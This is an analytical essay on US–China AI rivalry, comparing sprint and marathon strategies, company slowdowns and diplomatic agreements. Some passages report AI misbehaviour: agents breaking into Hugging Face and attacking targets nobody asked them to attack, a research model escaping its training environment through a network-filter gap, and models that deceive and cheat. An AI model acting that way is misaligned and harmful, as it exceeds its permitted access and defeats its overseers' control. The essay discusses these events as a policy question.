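Some Chinese companies speak much more like their American competitors. Chan says DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about reaching AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point and superintelligence the eventual goal. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Wu's speech suggests that Alibaba, at least, already believed in superintelligence a year earlier, though chief executives also say such things to investors.

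In a widely read post translated in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026), DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he expected AI to match or surpass his specialist programming within six months to a year. He said he kept working because other companies would build the same models even if he stopped, and felt he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also wanted the best AI to be open and cheap, and did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to provide it.

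Liu is one engineer and doesn't speak for his company or his government. But he reasons like someone in a race, even though outsiders often describe China as having declined to race. *America and China are stuck in different AI races* (Rapley, 2026) describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon. This is a fair summary of what the two governments emphasize, but it poorly describes what DeepSeek's staff think they are doing.

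### Mao's protracted war

Mao Zedong's theory of protracted war is the Chinese idea that foreigners most often connect with a long contest. He set it out in lectures at Yan'an in May and June 1938, almost a year into Japan's full-scale invasion. He was arguing against people who thought China was doomed and others who expected a quick victory.

Mao weighed Japan's stronger army and industry against its small size, limited manpower and lack of foreign support. China was weak, but it was vast and populous and could expect foreign help. He therefore predicted a war in three stages. First, Japan would attack and China would retreat, giving up territory to gain time. Then the war would reach a stalemate, in which Chinese guerrillas would wear down an overstretched Japan from behind its lines. Finally, the balance of power would shift in China's favor and China would counterattack.

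Mao argued that time helped the weaker side in a protracted war only if that side used it to mobilize its people and build up its forces. He also wanted individual battles to be fast. Chinese troops would concentrate against an isolated enemy unit, destroy it and move on. A follower of Mao could therefore favor a crash program in chips while still planning for a long contest.

AI fits easily into this scheme. China would survive the chip controls with efficient models, reach a balance with its own chips, and then pull ahead. Yang Jianlei, a contributor to the Hongqi Wengao discussion, made a roughly similar argument. He listed China's strengths as electricity, a complete industrial system, many uses for AI, data and a state that can concentrate resources. He listed its weaknesses as high-end training chips, an immature software ecosystem, too few basic researchers and a habit of following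 others' paths. He thought foreign pressure, combined with huge demand at home, could free China from what he called the Western "aesthetics of violence", piling up computing power and electricity.

The resemblance is weak evidence of Mao's influence, because nearly any competitor that is behind plans to survive, catch up and pass the leader. A text that applied his theory would name it, or explain which stage China is in and what would bring on the next. The People's Daily commentary and the Qiushi essay do neither. The newspaper's term for the long view, *changqi zhuyi*, is popular with Chinese investors and executives.

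Chinese officials turn to Mao Zedong in disputes with Washington. In April 2025, during the tariff war, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning posted a clip of a 1953 speech in which Mao Zedong vowed to fight on in Korea for as long as the Americans wanted. But his term "protracted war" is also everyday Chinese for any long and tiring effort, so it doesn't always refer to his theory. Foreigners seem to have supplied most of the protracted-war theory about AI, though someone writing on Chinese technology policy may well have applied Mao's ideas to it.

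The war with Japan reached the stalemate Mao had forecast, but outlasting a stronger rival was not enough for China to win. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of the fighting that forced Japan to surrender in 1945, which is a reason for caution in using his forecast.

### The Hundred-Year Marathon

Michael Pillsbury, a longtime consultant to Marshall's office who reads Chinese and served as a Pentagon official under Ronald Reagan, once favored close relations with Beijing. In *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), he wrote that he and most other American specialists had been deceived. He argued that Chinese hawks had followed a secret strategy since 1949 to replace the United States as the dominant power by 2049, the centenary of Communist rule.

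Pillsbury traced the strategy to the Warring States period, more than two thousand years ago, when rival kingdoms fought until one conquered the rest. He said its lessons were to keep a stronger rival complacent, win over his advisers, acquire his technology and wait. He based this on interviews with defectors, declassified documents and the writings of Chinese military hawks. His book became a bestseller. In 2018 Trump called him the leading authority on China, and in 2026 the Secretary of the Air Force put the book on a reading list.

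In *Shaky Foundations*, a 2019 article in the journal *Survival*, Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist who studies Chinese strategic thought, compared Pillsbury's claims with their sources. He concluded that the sources often did not support the claims, particularly where Pillsbury had drawn large conclusions from Chinese idioms and ancient stories. Other critics objected that Pillsbury had treated the hawks' views as those of the whole government.

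Pillsbury's defenders can reply that his footnotes don't show everything he learned from defectors and secret documents. The CIA, the FBI and the Pentagon all cleared the book, but such reviews protect secrets and don't certify that an argument is correct. A better defense is that China's ambition is real. At a Party congress in October 2017, Xi publicly set the goal of making China a global leader in national strength and influence by the middle of the century. But that public goal doesn't show that China has a secret plan, let alone one that has guided its decisions since 1949.

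Under Mao, China's leaders caused a famine that killed tens of millions of people and later shut the universities for years. Those decisions are hard to reconcile with a plan for technological leadership by 2049. Marshall's account of bureaucracies, with their quarrels, habits and sudden changes of direction, fits that record much better than his consultant's account of China as a steady strategist.

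If Johnston is right, Pillsbury's error is the reverse of mirror-imaging, because he credits China with never wavering from a plan when Americans know how badly their own government keeps to one. The supposed plan's secrecy also protects the theory from evidence, because hostile statements count as confirmation and friendly ones as deception. An analyst who applied the same method to AI would see open models as a trap, safety talks as a trick and the People's Daily's talk of a marathon as cover for a sprint. Any of these interpretations could be true, but before believing one, an analyst should be able to name something China might do that would show it to be false.

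### Preference, shortage or preparation

China's emphasis on patience and on using AI has at least three possible explanations. Its leaders may prefer to compete that way. They may want to race at the frontier but lack the chips. Or they may be preparing for a sprint without saying so.

The preference is an old one. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places Chinese AI policy in a long tradition of using science for economic development and state-building. But the shortage clearly matters too. Chan attributes China's approach to both the preference and the shortage, since Chinese laboratories developed efficient models largely because they had too little compute and capital. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese models were advanced enough to pose the risks Americans worry about, and said their makers "may need to speed up their pace". Huawei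 sells AI chips, so it has a commercial interest in faster development.

What China builds and pays for could separate the explanations better than what its leaders say.

| Evidence | If leaders prefer use | If chips are the obstacle | If they are preparing a sprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips and data centers | Mostly for running models, spread among many users | Mostly for training as soon as chips arrive | A few very large, guarded training sites |
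| Public money | Robots, worker training and help for adopters | Chipmaking first, then laboratories | Large budgets for a few laboratories, with little explanation |
| Openness | Laboratories keep publishing | Laboratories publish to win users despite scarce compute | The best laboratories go silent and their staff stop traveling |

The strongest evidence on chips is that Beijing restricted H200 imports and Moonshot, a Chinese AI lab, reportedly evaded China's import controls. If the government had urgently wanted better models this year, it would have allowed the imports, so it appears to have been willing to wait for Chinese suppliers. Moonshot acted as though chips were its main obstacle.

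China's chip suppliers are growing. Domestic chips made up nearly 41 percent of the country's AI chip market in 2025, Chan reports, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 percent or more before 2023. Huawei planned to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026. If a chip shortage explains the patience, the patience should fade as output rises. Suppose a company uses 40 of its 100 units of compute for training, then gains another 50. If it puts 45 of the new units into training, it was short of chips, but if it puts in only 10, it probably had other priorities.

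Construction is harder to interpret. The People's Daily commentary touted China's first computing pool with 100,000 chips. A pool that size is enough for serious training, but it can also serve many small users, and American companies install several hundred thousand chips in a single program. Satellite pictures of buildings and power lines would show a site's size but not what its chips are doing.

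China's public budgets favor AI use and self-reliance. Chan describes a $138 billion national venture fund with embodied AI as a key target, and a broad effort to make chipmaking equipment at home. Neither looks like preparation for a sprint in the next two years. Over ten years, though, a country planning a sprint would first want a secure chip supply, so the longer the period considered, the better this spending fits all three explanations.

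The openness of Chinese AI laboratories is some evidence that Beijing is not treating the competition as a sprint. They still publish model weights and detailed technical reports, and Beijing's draft export controls exempt open-source releases. A government that expected the next model to be decisive would be unlikely to let its companies give models away. However, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States, which points the other way. China could also have a secret program alongside the open ones, and the lack of public evidence for one would prove little.

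Marshall's Bayesian method shows how much each kind of evidence should change an analyst's estimates. Suppose an analyst starts by giving the three explanations equal odds. All three predict official talk of patience, so the People's Daily commentary doesn't change the odds. Now suppose the decision to turn away the H200s was 60 percent likely if leaders prefer to focus on using AI, 20 percent likely if chips are the obstacle, and 60 percent likely if leaders are preparing a later sprint on Chinese chips. The odds of the three explanations would then become 43, 14 and 43 percent.

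Suppose the leading laboratories stop publishing their models' weights. If the chance of that was 10 percent under a preference for use, 20 percent under a shortage and 60 percent under preparation, the probability of preparation rises to 78 percent. But companies also close their models to make money, as Alibaba has shown signs of doing. Raising the first two figures to 30 and 40 percent to account for this gives a 58 percent probability of preparation instead. The numbers are invented, but the commercial motive would make closed models weaker evidence of preparation whatever numbers were used.

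The record so far is consistent with a Chinese government that cares most about putting AI to use and becoming self-reliant, and with laboratories that would train larger models immediately if they had the chips. There is little evidence of a secret sprint, but the government's preference could change quickly. Its planners wanted a first-mover advantage in 2017, its theorists now write about an intelligence explosion, and by the end of the decade it may have enough domestic chips to act on either idea.

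## What a long-competition view changes in AI policy

The American government has to set AI policy without knowing whether a decisive threshold exists or how long China will stay patient. Advocates of the sprint and marathon views support many of the same policies. They disagree mostly about how much a country should give up for frontier AI and how much danger it should accept to stay ahead.

### What each view recommends

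Webster compared the camps on training, energy, talent and allies, but not on safety work, pauses or agreements. The table's rows on safety work, pauses, agreements, model weights and basic research follow from each view's assumptions.

| Choice | Sprint view | Marathon view |
|---|---|---|
| Training or deployment | Use most chips to train the next model | Use most chips to run models for users, and control costs |
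| Basic research | Favor work that could pay off within a few years | Fund work that may take decades |
| Energy | Build every kind of power plant quickly, for huge training campuses | Add solar, batteries and gas now, then advanced reactors and power lines |
| Talent | Give elite researchers visas at once | Train more people at home and recruit through partners such as India |
| Allies | Enforce strict chip embargoes | Build a wide network of partners, including in the Middle East and Africa |
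| Model weights | Guard them like nuclear weapon designs | Guard the most dangerous ones, and expect rivals to match the rest |
| Safety work | Do enough to control the winning system | Spend steadily, because small risks add up |
| Pauses | Pause only if the lead is long enough | Accept short pauses, because a lost lead can be regained |
| Agreements | Distrust any deal that a rival could break once and win | Use them while both sides expect further rounds |

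The views differ most on what to sacrifice. Webster thinks someone who consistently held the sprint view would cut back or even cancel the next American fighter aircraft and attack submarine to pay for AI. If AGI failed to arrive, the United States would have spent hundreds of billions of dollars and China might have secured its industrial dominance. He also expects Beijing to act aggressively, perhaps violently, if the sprint view is right, since second place would be permanent. That weakens the case for canceling the submarine, because a country that expects violence needs conventional forces.

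The two views support many of the same policies. Webster recommends closer cooperation between AI companies and the security services, well-funded universities, access to skilled workers from abroad and a pragmatic approach to energy. He also warns against tariffs on AI equipment from trusted partners, which raise American companies' costs and may divert technology to China. Because both views favor access to skilled foreign workers, the $100,000 visa fee of September 2025 is hard to justify on either.

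The federal government cannot set the pace of the country's AI development through its own spending. It spent $3.3 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2025, by Webster's figures, while private American investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024. Companies can move as fast as possible even if the government plans for a long competition. The government's stronger tools are permits, visas, chip controls and safety rules.

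### Choosing without knowing which view is right

A simple calculation with invented costs shows how likely a threshold must be before sprinting makes sense. Suppose that going steadily costs 100 if a threshold exists, because the rival crosses it first, and nothing if none exists. Sprinting costs 20 in wasted effort if no threshold exists, and nothing if one does. If p is the chance of a threshold, sprinting is better when

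100p > 20(1 − p),

which means when p is above 1 in 6. A sprinter doesn't have to think a threshold likely, so a critic who shows only that it is improbable has not refuted the case for sprinting.

Now suppose that sprinting also adds a 5 percent chance of a disaster costing 400. The expected loss from the disaster is 20, so sprinting is better only when

100p > 20(1 − p) + 20,

or when p is above 1 in 3. Other assumptions move the figure further.

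| What sprinting involves | Chance of a threshold above which it is better |
|---|---|
| No added danger | 17% |
| 5% added chance of disaster | 33% |
| 10% added chance of disaster | 50% |
| 5% added chance of disaster, and only half of sprints succeed | 57% |
| 25% added chance of disaster | Never better |

If each of the four conditions for a threshold has a 50 percent chance of holding when the ones before it hold, the chance of a threshold is 6 percent, too low to justify sprinting in any row. At 80 percent each, the chance is 41 percent, high enough to justify sprinting in the first two rows but not in the others. Two people who agree on the chance of a threshold can therefore still disagree about policy if they judge the danger differently.

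The calculation treats the danger as separate from the threshold, but a system powerful enough to settle the contest is probably also the most dangerous one. If only such a system could cause the disaster, a 5 percent risk would lower the break-even point to 1 in 5, because a sprinter would face the risk only when there was also something to win. If such a system carried a 20 percent risk, the break-even point would be 1 in 2. Restraint by one side also removes less of the danger when a sprinting rival is likely to cause the same disaster anyway.

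### Planning for a long run and a late sprint

Webster wants the United States to plan for a long contest while staying ready to sprint, without committing to either view. He thinks the marathon approach makes it easy to scale AI efforts up or down. Preparations could include the groundwork for an enormous government-scale campus for developing AGI.

Suppose the chance of a threshold is 20 percent. With the figures used above and no added danger, the expected loss is 16 from sprinting now and 20 from going steadily. A hedge that gives enough warning to sprint successfully half the time has an expected loss of 15 (5 for preparation, plus a 10 percent chance of losing 100). If the warning works 80 percent of the time, the expected loss falls to 9. If it works only 25 percent of the time, the expected loss is 20, the same as going steadily. Adding the 5 percent risk of disaster raises the expected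 loss to 36 for sprinting now, but only to 17 for the hedge with a 50 percent chance of warning. The hedge is attractive mainly because it postpones the danger until there is better evidence that the danger is worth accepting.

Governments may find it hard to get warning of a change in AI capabilities. Companies keep their best models inside the laboratory, and outside experts disagree about how to read the evidence they release. METR currently finds that the length of task AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would more than triple if a government took six months to notice a change and decide what to do.

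Some AI resources can be increased faster than others. Companies could move chips from serving customers to training within weeks, though somebody would have to compensate the customers. A new grid connection can take five years, and training a new researcher can take most of a decade. Webster's marathoners also want smaller data centers close to users, but these are poorly suited to a single huge training run, which works best with many chips in one place. A government that wants to keep the option of a late sprint therefore has to pay for some large sites with spare power, which a pure marathoner wouldn't build.

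The United States could probably manage a late sprint today because its companies already own most of what they would need. China would have more trouble until it can make enough advanced chips. But a late sprint would leave the least time for testing just as the systems became most powerful, so preparing for one has to include safety research.

### Amodei's proposal to slow down

Dario Amodei of Anthropic once used China as an argument against slowing down. He told ChinaTalk that one objection to AI legislation, that China would "just jump ahead and beat us", was "absolutely correct".

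On 12 September 2026, Amodei himself called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He was also alarmed by the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

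His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators such as METR much the same access as employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies kept their safety promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

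Amodei thought a slowdown would have been pointless in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can study these faults directly. He thought an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) could greatly reduce the risk.

It is unclear where that year or two would come from. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) points out that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he puts that lead at rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

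If the United States is seven months ahead and halves its pace while China continues at full speed, China draws level after 14 months. In that time the United States makes the progress it would have made in seven months at full speed, so it gains seven months for safety work, equal to its lead. A gentler slowdown would spread the same seven months over a longer period.

Amodei can get his year or two if the lead grows or if China slows down as well. Anthropic has estimated that stricter enforcement of chip controls and action against copying could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months, so his slowdown relies heavily on those policies. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a slower American frontier would also slow Chinese companies. In the example, if halving the American pace cut China's by a quarter, China would need 28 months to catch up and the United States would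 gain 14 months for safety. This argument depends heavily on how much Chinese progress relies on American models, which nobody has measured.

### A second essay and its critics

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and proposed principles for a law that would let the government block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk to the public. Companies would also have to wait, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. He supported cooperation with China on safety but wanted to keep export controls.

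Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day waiting period. It has also postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and other safety-related projects.

These measures may gain little time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a model of AI progress to estimate their effect. A 60-to-90-day waiting period for every improvement, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. A permanent 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week postponement of pretraining would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other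 research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this last estimate is slightly too low, and all the estimates are very uncertain.

Lifland also thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. The plan makes sense if he is right about how long safety takes, but a three-month pause to find out whether a deal is possible would use up almost half of a seven-month lead.

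Other critics asked who should control the pace. Karpf (2026) objected in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* to letting the industry regulate itself, particularly on the advice of the company that was winning. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. He also noted that Amodei's concern had not led Anthropic to delay its share sale. The sale raised $81 billion in November, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

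The November essay partly answers Karpf, because it proposes laws and would give a government agency real power. It does not answer the objection in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic draws competitors into a race to superintelligence even as it encourages them to adopt better safety practices. Mowshowitz does accept Amodei's reply on China, which is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back.

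### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI's pauses between August and October 2026 are the best available evidence on what a company loses by stopping. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

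On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Gonzales (2026) reported the next day, in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. This was the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

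The second pause was broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filters. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to keep training its frontier models. Its revenue rose 18 percent in the second quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (Liu, 2026), a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In racing models, a developer that is behind often takes more risks. OpenAI paused anyway, although its own safety policy and the embarrassment of the Hugging Face attack left it with less choice than usual.

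OpenAI says its August pause hurt its competitive position, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), but there is little sign that it lost customers. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that by 11 September, demand for Astra was straining OpenAI's computing capacity so badly that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Any loss is more likely to appear later, since Altman said the pause would affect more distant releases.

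The two timed pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If all progress had stopped for that long, the longest tasks OpenAI's models can complete would be about 15 percent shorter than they would otherwise have been, at the current rate of growth measured by METR. This is a rough upper limit, and the real loss was probably smaller because other research continued. The estimate excludes the delay to the largest training run, which could have set OpenAI back further.

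Safety also requires ongoing compute. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires about 20 percent more compute for the inference it covers, according to Liu. Even if monitoring added 20 percent to all of the company's computing, algorithms that become six times as efficient each year would make up the difference in about five weeks. OpenAI would stay about five weeks behind where it would have been without the monitoring, but the gap would not grow.

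Both delays are short compared with the four to eight months by which Chinese models trail American ones. They are more significant relative to the gaps between American companies, which Amodei says are rarely more than a few months. Fear of China is therefore a weak reason to refuse a pause of a few weeks, but fear of a domestic competitor is a stronger one. Washington can address the domestic problem by imposing the same rules on every American developer.

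AI companies have at least discussed coordinated limits on development. In September, Altman raised the idea of a pause coordinated with rival laboratories, Siddiqui reported. Elon Musk responded to Amodei's first essay by posting "Dario is right", according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to document their safeguards before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It later proposed shared limits, arguing that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground.

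Outsiders still can't distinguish a pause for safety from a training run that went badly. Liu reports that some Chinese readers suspected OpenAI of using safety as an excuse. Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts. They would be even more necessary in a coordinated pause, because each company would want proof that the others had stopped.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about serious AI incidents, according to a White House fact sheet cited in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The two governments had not made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

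Trump and Xi did not agree to any limits on AI at their summit. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the meeting had produced "no specific new AI developments", according to *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026). Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump said he would leave American regulation as it was.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*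 (2026) notes that neither government has explained how this would work. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike or only switches the system on.

The American rule on Chinese companies' remote use of chips took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting. Marshall would not have seen a contradiction between the two, because he expected arms control to shape the competition without ending it. The first SALT agreement froze the number of missile launchers, and both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. A limit on the computing power used in training would probably similarly push both countries to work harder on algorithms. It might still be worth having if it slowed the most dangerous work, but negotiators would need to consider where the effort would go next.

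An incident channel between the United States and China would be modest, but it suits a long contest. Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967, though it didn't reduce either side's forces. An AI channel could help if an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers during a test, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the break-in was an accident or an attack, and a prompt explanation could matter. But Washington would first have to learn of the incident from the company, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules.

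People who see AI rivalry as a sprint have reason to want either a much stronger agreement or none at all, because a promise without inspection offers little protection if a single violation could decide the contest. Rivals who expect many more rounds can sustain an agreement with weaker inspection, since each side can respond to cheating. Both views support an incident channel between the two countries, because it requires neither to give up an advantage.

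### Whether the marathon view breeds complacency

A government that expects the contest to last for decades may decide it doesn't have to act this year. People's Daily used the marathon image to calm readers who feared China was falling behind, and American officials could use it to calm voters. A deadline, such as the one John F. Kennedy set for reaching the moon, can attract money and cooperation that an open-ended task can't.

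Under the long-competition framework, a country can still lose a lot by delaying. If AI raises output by 4 percent a year in both countries but one starts three years late, that country stays about 11 percent behind for as long as both continue at the same pace. Marshall wrote his 1972 report partly because he thought years of easy superiority had made American planners wasteful. American Global Strategies also used the marathon label while demanding urgent action.

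The sprint view can also encourage complacency. A government that expects to win within two years has little reason to repair the grid or train technicians. Anthropic, though it treats competition with China as urgent, wrote that America's present task is "largely to avoid squandering our advantage". An official satisfied with the current lead could cite that as a reason to do very little.

The objection is strongest against Webster's hedge. Spare power, secure sites and trained staff look wasteful in every year without an emergency, so legislators will be tempted to cut them first. Governments can reduce this risk by publishing yearly measurements and deciding in advance which results would trigger faster spending. The measurements could include the wait for a grid connection, the share of small firms using AI and China's lag on private tests. This would replace a single distant deadline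 with several nearer ones, though a determined legislature could still ignore them.

### Whether assuming rivalry helps to create it

Edemilson Paraná argued in Beijing Review that if each government assumes the other will always be hostile, it may treat every defensive step as a threat and respond in a way that confirms the other's fears. Bauschard, citing a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, warns that if Beijing believed American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or attack the American AI effort before the American advantage became permanent.

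That danger is a better argument against the sprint view than against the marathon view. A state that believes it is about to lose forever has a reason to strike first. If both governments expect any lead to fade, waiting and catching up is safer than war. Bauschard opposes giving up on AI in the hope that America's adversaries will do the same. He wants people who call for beating China to explain which capability matters, how large the gap would have to be and how long it would last.

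History only partly supports the objection. China's chip fund and its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI predate the American chip controls, so the controls did not create those ambitions, though they strengthened Beijing's case for self-reliance. Marshall and Schlesinger also doubted that each side's buildup simply triggers the other's.

A government that assumes a rivalry is endless can also fail to notice when it is ending. In January 1989 Brent Scowcroft, the new American national security adviser, said the Cold War was not over and suspected Gorbachev of trying to make trouble within the Western alliance. The Berlin Wall fell before the end of the year. Planners are less likely to make this mistake if they treat permanence as a working assumption rather than a fact, and give some probability to a settlement.

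Small agreements can help American analysts revise their estimate of whether Beijing would accept lasting mutual restraint on AI. Suppose they put the chance at 20 percent. Suppose also that a government willing to accept restraint would honestly report an AI incident 90 percent of the time, while an unwilling one would report it honestly 50 percent of the time, for its own convenience. After three honest reports, the analysts should raise their estimate to about 59 percent. If the first incident were concealed instead, they should lower it from 20 percent to about 5. An incident-reporting channel can provide this evidence only if both governments first agree on what they have to report.
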